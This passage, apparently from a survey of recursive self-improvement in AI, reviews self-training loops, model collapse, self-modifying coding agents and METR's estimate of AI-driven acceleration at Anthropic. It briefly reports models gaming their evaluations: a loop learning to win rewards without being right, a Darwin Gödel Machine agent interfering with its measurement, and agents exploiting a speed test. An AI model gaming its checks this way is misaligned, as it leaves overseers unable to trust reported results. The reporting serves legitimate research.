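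The loop did much worse on school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% after 36 rounds. Ten more rounds with hints brought it to only 10.7%. By then the model had stalled with most of the practice problems still unsolved, and its training data covered less than 29% of them.

Checking answers against a list also doesn't separate good reasoning from bad. On a multiple-choice question with five options, about one random guess in five is right, and the reasoning before it goes into the training data, however bad it is. Zelikman and colleagues tried making the model's output more random to get more correct answers. More answers were right for the wrong reasons, and the resulting models were worse.

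*Better, Faster* (2026) ran STaR and a similar method for five rounds on medical questions, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Both improved at first and then declined, perhaps because easy questions came to dominate the training data. A new method that collected more hard examples improved in every round, but by less each time.

### The model as its own judge

Many requests, such as those for advice or a short story, have no single correct answer. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) therefore had a model score its own answers. They first trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer out of five. The model then wrote four answers to each new request and scored each answer three times. They trained it to make the answer with the highest average score more likely and the one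 with the lowest less likely.

Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model. Their model won 9.94% of the comparisons after training on the human examples, 15.38% after one round on its own output, and 20.44% after two. The gain ratio, which is the second gain divided by the first, was 0.93, so the gains had barely shrunk. The model also became a better judge without any new examples of judging. It agreed with people about which of two answers was better 78.7% of the time at the start and 81.7% at the end. A better judge should select better training data, so this loop had a recursive element.

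The win rates may exaggerate the improvement, because the model's answers more than doubled in average length and judges tend to prefer longer answers. The model also improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign that it was mainly learning to use knowledge it already had. They expected the gains to level off in practice, but did not run the loop long enough to find out when.

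*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran the loop for four rounds with a smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and added training for the judge. The model scored one answer several times, then acted as a "meta-judge" that compared two of these judgments and chose the better one. The following win rates against GPT-4 Turbo include a correction for length:

| Method | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
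|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 25.47% | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% |
| With judge training in rounds 1 and 2 | 25.47% | 27.85% | 32.66% | 35.45% | 39.44% |

Without judge training, the gain fell from 4.5 points in the third round to 0.6 in the fourth. Judge training avoided this slowdown but introduced a bias. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round of training. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. When nearly every answer scores close to 5, it is hard to tell from the scores which answers are better.

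Lenat had protected part of EURISKO's code because the program's rules could interfere with their own scores. Here the same model wrote the responses, judged them and then judged its own judgments, so nothing outside the loop could correct the drift.

Other self-judging systems got worse even sooner. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) tested two methods on a version of Llama 3, and both did worse in the third round. One method's win rate rose from 20.3% to 21.8%, then fell to 16.9%. The researchers had used the same requests in every round and suspected that new ones would have reduced the decline.

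### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can gain from its own judgment only if selecting answers makes them better on average. Suppose it answers a fraction *p* of questions correctly. As a judge, it accepts a fraction *a* of its correct answers and a fraction *b* of its wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then:

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If the model answers 60% of questions correctly and accepts 80% of its correct answers but only 30% of its wrong ones, 80% of the accepted answers are correct. If it accepts 90% of both, the share of correct answers stays at 60%, and training on the accepted answers teaches it nothing about which are correct.

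To improve by training on its own output, a model must accept correct answers more often than wrong ones (*a* > *b*). This is often loosely described as judging better than it writes. It is easy for sudoku, where checking a completed grid takes much less work than filling it in. It is harder for questions of fact, because a model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will probably use the same date to check its answer.

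The formula also explains why gains shrink even when the judge stays equally accurate. If training makes the model reproduce the accepted mixture exactly, the model in the example goes from 60% correct to 80%, then 91%, then 97%. In practice the judge's task also gets harder, because a growing share of the remaining wrong answers are ones it can't detect.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much models' answers to school mathematics problems improved when the models filtered their own work. With one method of checking, filtering improved the results of a 7-billion-parameter model by a relative 7.5%, but worsened those of a 14-billion-parameter model from the same series by 6.1%. With a different method, the larger model's results improved by 1.8%. Whether a model can learn from its own judgment therefore depends partly on how researchers ask for that judgment.

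Another option is to have the model answer a question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. This works when the model is usually right. But if it gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, training will reinforce the mistake. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments in which this method at first improved both the model and its choice of answers. With prolonged training, performance suddenly collapsed after the model had learned to get high rewards without being right.

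### Model collapse

Errors accumulate when language models train on their own unfiltered output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied models in which each generation learns from text generated by the previous one. They called the result model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output has little variety and looks very different from the original data.

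Rare subjects can disappear even when each model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose a collection of texts covers 100 unusual subjects, each of which makes up one text in a thousand. A model learns these frequencies exactly and writes 1,000 texts, which are the next model's only training data. The chance that a particular unusual subject does not appear in them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Later models cannot learn about a missing subject, so it is lost permanently. On average, about 37 of the 100 subjects will have disappeared after one generation, 53 after two and 84 after ten. A subject that makes up a tenth of the texts is very unlikely to disappear within ten generations.

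Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model with 125 million parameters. Training it on Wikipedia text lowered its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, from 115 to 34. When later generations learned only from text written by the previous model, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor.

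#### The reply: add the new data to the old

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most such experiments discard the old data in each round, whereas in practice text accumulates. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. Later models got worse when each new set of generated stories replaced the last, but did as well as the first model or better when the researchers kept the original stories and added the new ones to them.

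For simple linear models, they could prove why. Suppose that learning from one set of data introduces an error of size *e*. If each new set replaces the last, the errors add up in full:

*e* + *e* + *e* + …

If the data accumulate, the newest set is a smaller part of the total each time, and the sum is at most:

*e* + *e*/4 + *e*/9 + *e*/16 + …

After ten rounds the total is 10*e* with replacement and about 1.55*e* with accumulation. With accumulation it never exceeds 1.65*e*, however many rounds follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested whether more data alone would stop the models from getting worse. When they used equally large sets of purely machine-written stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly, so the original data were essential.

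The reply doesn't cover every case. In its own test with a program that generated pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the damage but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), Seddik, Chen and colleagues found that collapse in a mathematical model is avoidable only if the amount of synthetic data stays below some maximum.

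The disagreement is partly about the definition of collapse, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only errors that grow without limit. Avoiding collapse also falls far short of self-improvement. Keeping the original data stops a model from forgetting what was in them, but making the new data better than the model's usual output requires some way of selecting the better outputs.

### Checkable rewards and problems the model sets itself

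By 2025 many researchers were using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead of training models to imitate good answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek have used this method to train models that reason at length before answering. People still have to supply the problems, and usually the answers.

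In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model set its own problems. It might write a program that doubles every number in a list, and choose the input (1, 4). A computer runs the program and gets (2, 8). The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples. The computer checks the result, so the model can't reward itself for a wrong answer.

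The model also earns a reward for setting good problems. If *s* is the fraction of its attempts that succeed, the reward is 1 − *s*, but problems it always or never solves earn nothing. A problem it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. This pushes the model towards problems just within its reach, much as AlphaZero learned by playing an opponent as strong as itself.

Training on these coding problems also improved the models' mathematics. Average scores rose by 10.9 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 15.2 for a version already trained more heavily on code. Among the code versions, the overall gain rose with size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. How much a model gained therefore depended on what it started with. The "zero" in the name applies only to the loop, because the models had already learned from an enormous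 amount of human text and code.

#### R-Zero and what went wrong after round three

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, also did without the outside checker. They made two copies of a model, a questioner that writes mathematics problems and a solver that answers each one many times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct. The questioner gets the highest reward when the solver gives that answer half the time, which should mean the problem is neither too easy nor too hard. The paper reported a gain of 6.49 points on mathematics tests for a model with 4 billion parameters.

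Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero on the same model for ten rounds. The model's average score rose from 46.17 to 49.10 in the third round, then fell to 34.60 by the tenth. They used a stronger outside model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to examine what the questioner had written, and found two problems.

Many of the questions were invalid, for example because they left out a necessary condition or contradicted themselves. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter made this worse, because it kept questions that the solver answered inconsistently, and questions that make no sense also get inconsistent answers. Fewer than 28% of the questions that passed the filter in the fifth round were valid.

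The questioner also repeated itself. By the fifth round, five types of problem made up 69% of the training questions, up from 17% in the first. R-Zero penalised repetition but compared only the wording of questions, so the questioner could reuse a problem by changing its numbers and phrasing.

The answers also got worse. By round ten, the solver's most common answer was correct for only about 2% of the valid questions, so the solver was training almost entirely on wrong answers, as NELL had trained on its own false beliefs.

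Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions were a cause. They took 1,273 questions, had GPT-5.6 Sol repair the 507 invalid ones, and trained the same model separately on the original and repaired sets. The model scored 46.54 with the original set and 49.91 with the repaired one.

Their own system, R-Quest, first trains the solver to recognise invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6 Sol. It also uses an unchanged copy of the starting model to catch repeated problems. R-Quest stayed above R-Zero's best score in all ten rounds and finished at 51.92. Without the check for invalid questions, it too collapsed in the later rounds.

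This repair prevented the decline, but it didn't produce continuing improvement. R-Quest had already reached 51.64 within the first five rounds, so the next five added only 0.28 points to its best score. The solver got better at recognising invalid questions as training went on, but it still relied on the outside model, which labelled a tenth of its training data in each round.

### How many rounds the gains last

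Other recent systems have also made most of their gains early. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained models to search for information using questions the models had written themselves, and found little or no improvement after the second round. *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model to rewrite formal proofs, for example to make them shorter. Most of the gains came in the first two or three rounds, and later rounds brought no progress or made the model worse. The researchers think the model had learned the common ways to improve a proof and was finding few new ones.

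*MM-Zero* (2026) is an exception so far. Its models generate their own images and questions about them. One model's score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising in the fifth. This is encouraging because R-Zero began to decline after three rounds, but five rounds are too few to tell whether the gains will last.

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading models. Larger models gained more in *Absolute Zero*, and they may also keep improving for more rounds. The number of rounds before a small model stalls is therefore a poor guide to when a large one would.

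The supply of questions can matter as much as the model. *RemoteZero* (2026) trained a model to reason about images of the Earth without giving it correct answers. On a fixed set of questions, its test accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, when it was levelling off. The researchers then doubled the amount of data at each stage and concluded that the plateau had come mainly from the limited supply of questions. The additional questions came from an existing dataset, not from the model.

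## Language-model agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a trained language model, called the base model, and a scaffold, the code, prompts, memory and tools that turn the model's text into actions. The scaffold determines, for example, which files the model sees and what happens when a test fails. Because the scaffold is a program, an agent that can edit programs can edit its own scaffold. Retraining the base model is slow and expensive, and Ren and colleagues note that changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo.

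These systems usually can't change the base model, the test that scores each version, or the rule that decides which versions to keep. Keeping the test fixed prevents problems like the one in EURISKO, where a rule with access to its own score recorded itself as the source of other rules' discoveries. The fixed base model also limits how much the agent can improve, because a better scaffold can only make better use of the abilities the model already has.

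### STOP: an improver applied to itself

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program they called an improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver prompted a language model several times for a better version and returned the one that scored highest. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new improver by the quality of the programs it produced on a separate task.

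Average results improved over successive rounds when GPT-4 was the base model, but got worse when the same loop used the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also proposed well-known search methods, such as genetic algorithms, for the improver to use.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine could change its code only after proving that the change was worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with one simple coding agent, built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and view or replace whole files. The system then repeated these steps:

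1. It chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores were more likely to be chosen, and those that already had many working children were less likely, but every agent had some chance.
2. It used the logs of the parent's coding tests to write a description of one new feature.
3. The parent added the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempted 10 coding tasks. If it did well enough, it attempted 50 more, and the strongest agents went on to a total of 200.
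5. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real Python projects, up from 20% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and incurred what the builders called "significant API costs" for using the base model.

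Many of the improvements were things a human programmer might have added. For example, the agent learned to replace a few lines instead of an entire file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. Making several attempts uses more computing than making one, which may account for part of the higher score.

The new scaffold worked with other base models too, but how much it helped varied greatly:

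| Base model | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

With the original scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor. It needed the better tools before its greater ability showed.

#### Removing self-modification or the archive

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to test which ones mattered. In one version, the original agent made every change instead of the improved agents. Scores rose early, but the gains soon tapered off. Another version had no archive and always built on the latest agent that could still edit code, so a bad change made later improvements harder. The full system did better than both versions on both benchmarks.

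The archive was useful because progress sometimes required keeping a version that scored lower than its parent. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two such versions, created in rounds 4 and 56. Similarly, in Avida, a harmful mutation came just before the hardest function. However, the version without an archive was a weak baseline because it kept changes that left the agent working even when they lowered its score. A system that returned to its best agent after a bad change would have been harder to beat.

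In a side experiment on reducing false statements, one agent raised its score by interfering with the measurement instead of solving the problem. The main runs ended after 80 rounds, and the builders left open whether longer runs would have brought further gains.

### Good coders are not always good parents

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that solves more coding tasks will also make better changes to itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 0 would mean the two scores were unrelated and 1 that one predicted the other perfectly. An agent's own score was therefore a poor guide to how its descendants would do.

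Their system judges a parent by its whole family:

family score = tasks passed by the agent and all its descendants / tasks they attempted

The Huxley-Gödel Machine favors parents with high family scores, which pool an agent's results with those of its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants pass 9 of 30, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 18 of 30. A has the better individual score, but the machine would usually choose B because its family score is 22/40, or 55%, compared with 15/40, or 37.5%, for A. Family scores correlated with the descendants' best results at 0.78 and 0.63 after direct overlaps were removed from the data.

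Wang and colleagues compared their method with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, an agent that *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as editing its entire codebase, with the best version so far doing the editing. All three started from the same agent, which solved 40% of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each could run up to 800 tests:

| Method | Final score | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
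| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 |

The top two scores differ by only two tasks out of 60, so the reduction in computing time is the more convincing result. SICA got stuck after 360 tests because it kept sending requests that were too long for the base model to process.

In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On unseen tasks from a related benchmark, its score rose less, from 34.8% to 40.1%. The leading human-designed agent solved 39.6% of those tasks with the same base model. Humans improved the loop by devising the new method of choosing parents, which the agents could not change.

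### How to test for recursive improvement

An agent that gets better at coding may not have become better at making improvements. To find out whether the improvement is recursive, researchers can compare an old version of the system with a new one as follows:

1. Give both versions the same program to improve, the same base model and the same computing budget.
2. Let each version build successors to that program.
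3. Score the best successor from each on tasks that neither version has seen.
4. Repeat the comparison several times, because one version may be lucky.

Let *G*(*I*) be the average gain that an improver *I* achieves under these conditions. The improvement is recursive if *G*(new) is greater than *G*(old).

Both versions need to start from the same program. If each worked on its own code, the new version would start with a higher score and with the easiest improvements already made. It might then gain less than the old version even if it was better at making improvements.

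STOP compared improvers by what they produced, and with GPT-4 the later improvers did better. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first ablation also comes close to this test, because it gave the original agent and the evolving agents 80 rounds each with the same base models. The evolving agents did better, which is evidence of some recursive improvement. But the ablation didn't equalize computing, and the evolving agents may have used more in each round. MetaRSI, the experiment described at the start, did use equal budgets, and its rewritten improver gained more than the original.

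### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the part that decides what to change next, and the agents couldn't modify it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made this part editable in *Hyperagents* (2026). A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can change both the task agent and itself.

This is especially useful outside programming. An agent that gets better at fixing code may also get better at fixing its own code, but one that gets better at judging research papers probably won't. The researchers therefore also had hyperagents predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper, and write the reward functions used to train a simulated four-legged robot.

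On papers held back for testing, the hyperagents' median accuracy over five runs rose from 0% to 71%. The starting score was low because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right one. Still, a reviewing agent designed by people scored only 63%. When the researchers kept the original meta agent throughout, the median stayed at 0%. The Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to the task by hand, reached 59%, not significantly different from the hyperagents' 71%.

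Some of the meta agents' changes were to the improvement process itself, such as adding a record of earlier scores and a memory for notes about what had worked. According to one note, the latest version accepted 94% of papers, and accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52% because an earlier change had overcorrected. The next version had stricter criteria for accepting a paper.

The researchers then ran a version of the test for recursion on a new subject, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They took hyperagents that had evolved on papers and robots and stopped their meta agents from changing any further. Each combination of old and new parts had 50 rounds to produce a better task agent:

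| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Median gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 points |
| Original | Evolved | 10 points |
| Evolved | Original | 62 points |
| Evolved | Evolved | 63 points |

The first and third rows differ only in the meta agent, so almost all the benefit came from using a better one. This is the clearest positive result for recursive improvement in these systems, and it carried over to a subject the meta agents had never worked on.

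The gain is less impressive than it looks, since the agents' initial score of zero was again partly due to the format of their answers. The test also does not show that the evolved improver could eventually get further. In a longer comparison, the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds. Runs that began with an evolved hyperagent reached 64%, and those that began with the original reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved improver may therefore have mainly provided a head start. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, and note that the tasks, the base models and the evaluation all stayed fixed.

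### AIDE²: eight days without human help

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built at the company Weco AI to improve agents that do AI research. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which then works on research tasks such as training a model to reach a higher score. The inner agent has a fixed amount of money to spend on each task, so a new version can't win just by using more computing. The inner agent sees public scores as it works, but the system uses private scores on different data to decide whether to keep the rewrite.

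In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which each in turn became the new best version. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two of the seven improvements came within the first six proposals. The other five took another 79 proposals, and the last 14 brought none. Two further runs produced only two and four improvements.

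The original inner agent always built on its best solution so far. The final version divided its effort among five approaches, and every five steps it developed the best solution using a different approach. *FML-bench* (2026), a study of research agents, offers some support for this change. It found that always building on the best solution worked nearly as well as the best of the more elaborate searches, but an agent that explored more widely when progress stalled did better than either. AIDE² also shortened the prompts to the base model, by a factor of 7 on one benchmark and about 50 on two others, which left more of the budget for trying solutions.

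Other changes were less useful. One new rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but it never affected a choice in the tests the researchers checked. The rule survived anyway, as code with no effect can in genetic programming. Another change fixed a scoring script that crashed on every test case if one case failed. The fix was sensible, but it could have raised the grade without improving the solutions.

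Results on tasks outside the loop are therefore more informative. The final version matched or beat Weco's own agent on four other benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the tasks used to select rewrites. But an earlier version, from step 47, did better than the final one on two of the four. The final version was also less prone to finding false improvements. When agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors, the share of cases in which they exploited the speed test without a matching benefit in real use fell from 55% to 32%.

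Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted version becomes the code that the next round edits. But Weco's human-designed agent did all the editing during the eight days, and no improved version replaced it, so the run demonstrated repeated improvement but did not meet the stricter definition of recursive improvement.

They tested for recursion separately in an "ignition test". The agent from step 47 and Weco's own agent each spent 50 rounds improving the same inner agent, and the researchers ran each combination three times. The average final grades were 0.780 for the agent from step 47 and 0.782 for Weco's. The agent from step 47 approached its final grade after about 20 rounds, compared with 40 for Weco's, but the runs varied too much to show that it was faster. More runs would have been too expensive.

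This was a demanding comparison because it pitted the agent from step 47 against a strong human-designed agent, not the simple version it had descended from. The tie doesn't rule out that the newer agent was a better improver than its ancestor. Both averages were also close to the 0.778 reached in the eight-day run, so there may have been little left to gain on these tasks from changing the scaffold.

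Wu and colleagues similarly concluded in their September 2026 review of the field that some systems had improved the way they produced updates, but that no study had established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### Can agents improve the way models learn?

Agents that can change only their scaffolds will eventually need a better base model to keep improving. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *AI4AI-Bench* whether agents could help produce one by improving training algorithms. They argue that a better algorithm is especially valuable because every later training run can use it, including the run that produces the next agent.

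The benchmark contains ten research projects, most of which train a model. An agent has four hours on one graphics processor to rewrite the project's algorithm, with a quick, rough measure to guide it. The researchers then run the new code from the beginning, for up to 12 hours, and score the resulting model with a test that the agent couldn't use. The original algorithm scores 0.1, and better results score:

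0.1 + 0.9 × (new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

In one project, the original algorithm produced a model that solved 17% of a set of puzzles. An agent that raised this to 54.9% scored 0.51.

Six AI systems, most tested at several levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent produced something worse than the original algorithm or nothing usable. The scale makes the successes look small because a perfect score of 1 is impossible on some tasks. In a project on shrinking a language model, for example, the smaller model would have to predict every word with complete certainty to score 1. One agent reduced that model's perplexity from 53.4 to about 13, a large improvement, but scored only 0.42.

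Chi and colleagues were also able to classify 263 submissions by what the agents had changed. Of these, 141 changed only how the training run was carried out, such as its length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for instance by giving it a different goal or a new source of feedback. These scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems were more likely to attempt such changes, so the changes may not explain the whole difference. With more reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

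Agents elsewhere have had similar trouble going beyond small adjustments. Chi and colleagues cite a comparison of standard methods for finding settings with autoresearch, a project in which an agent edits a single training file and tests each change in a five-minute run. The agent's edits amounted to a search for better settings, and the standard methods did better in the comparison.

Some of the highest scores in AI4AI-Bench came from methods that would not help much with other models. In the puzzle project, several agents generated large numbers of puzzles, calculated the best moves and trained the model to copy them. They reached a perfect score, but the method works only when a program can already calculate the right answer. Each agent had just one session, and nobody used its algorithm to train a better agent. AI4AI-Bench therefore measures a skill that recursive self-improvement would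 need, but does not test whether each improved agent could keep producing a better one.

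## Evidence from AI companies that use AI to build AI

Unlike the agents in AI4AI-Bench, an AI company can use an improvement to train its next model, then use that model to help build the one after. The self-improving system is the whole company, including its staff, computers and models. People still make many of the decisions. They also hire colleagues, buy chips and read other companies' papers, so the models may improve quickly for reasons unrelated to AI's help in building them.

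### AlphaEvolve at Google

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It evolves programs much as genetic programming does, except that Gemini, Google's language model, writes the changes. Engineers supply a program, mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may alter, and write the code that scores each version. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of good versions and includes some of them when it prompts Gemini to write a better one.

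Google used AlphaEvolve on its own operations. The system found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made a routine used in training Gemini 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, so the routine had probably taken up about a twentieth of that time.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so in the second result an AI system sped up the training of its own successor. But engineers had chosen the problem and written the evaluator, and evaluation was easy because it only required timing a routine. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each cycle took months. Finishing a training run 1% sooner also doesn't make the next Gemini noticeably better at finding further savings. Yampolskiy's self-compiling compiler similarly got faster without getting better at optimising.

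### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the share was in the low single digits in February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024.

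WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) reports that engineers still choose the work, review the changes and decide what to merge. Anthropic did not present the figures as evidence of full recursive self-improvement, which it defines as an AI system designing its own successor without human help. The Decoder adds that the real productivity gain is unclear.

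Lines of code are a weak measure of research progress. One programmer may need 50 lines for a job that another does in 500, and a company that counts lines will credit the second with ten times the work. When code takes less effort to write, people also do things they would not have bothered with before. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) therefore separated speed (how much less time a task takes) from value (what a person's team or managers would find valuable). If a researcher who used to choose one experiment a week with care now runs eight but still gets one useful result, the amount of code has risen eightfold without speeding up the research.

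Still, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code implies for researchers' total output. Consider someone who spends half the day writing code and the other half on work that has to keep pace with it, such as deciding what to test and interpreting results. If writing code took no time, this person could spend the whole day on the other work and do twice as much of it, so the amount of code would only double too. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work was less of a bottleneck than in this example, or that the new code is less useful per line.

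Kwa (2026) assumed that new code was as good and as concise as the old, and found that every economic model he considered implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. This result depends heavily on the assumption. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and a reply to Kwa describes a company where people test more product ideas than before but find good ones about as often. The code figures show that Claude now writes much of the code at Anthropic, but only measurements of the AI models themselves can show whether they are improving faster.

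### METR's assessment: the method

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, attempted this between August 12 and October 29, 2026. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, staffing and AI use, and let it interview about fifteen employees. METR asked for material item by item, and Anthropic refused a few requests. METR did not try out the unreleased models. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis.

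Park (2026), in *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가*, a detailed summary in Korean, explains how METR defined its terms. Acceleration is the ratio of two growth rates, so an acceleration of 2 means that a company makes two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in one. METR distinguished three growth rates:

- the historical rate, from before the trend changed;
- the current rate, in October 2026;
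- the rate Anthropic would have had in October 2026 if it couldn't use AI.

METR illustrated the difference with invented numbers. Suppose some measure of progress used to double every year, now grows ninefold, and would triple without AI. For quantities that multiply like this, the ratio of growth rates is a ratio of logarithms:

acceleration compared with the past = log 9 / log 2 ≈ 3.2

acceleration due to AI = log 9 / log 3 = 2

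Progress in this example is more than three times as fast as it was, but AI has only doubled it, so something else explains the rest. Researchers can measure the historical and current rates, but they can only guess the rate without AI, because nobody observed Anthropic working without it in October 2026.

### The estimate that progress has doubled

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year from then on, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

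The interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. These gave values from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

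The estimate also depends on the choice of models, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap: the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

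Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could attribute the change to a single jump with Claude Mythos, after which progress continued at its old rate. Newer, unreleased models, however, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change more plausible.

Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. They had expected a large acceleration to be difficult because research has diminishing returns and much of it depends on computing power.

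The restriction to "well-specified tasks" is important because a task with a clear goal and a gradable answer has a built-in evaluator, which helped AlphaZero and which NELL lacked. METR was less sure that Anthropic's models were improving as quickly at broader and vaguer work, and deciding which research to do is work of that kind. The best models also already got nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

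### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounted for 80% of the 14 extra points a year, Anthropic would have gained about 18 points a year without it instead of 29. AI would then have made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast.

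The interviews support a large role for AI but don't establish how large. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments that needed a day or two of programming, and that with AI's help they now tested many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

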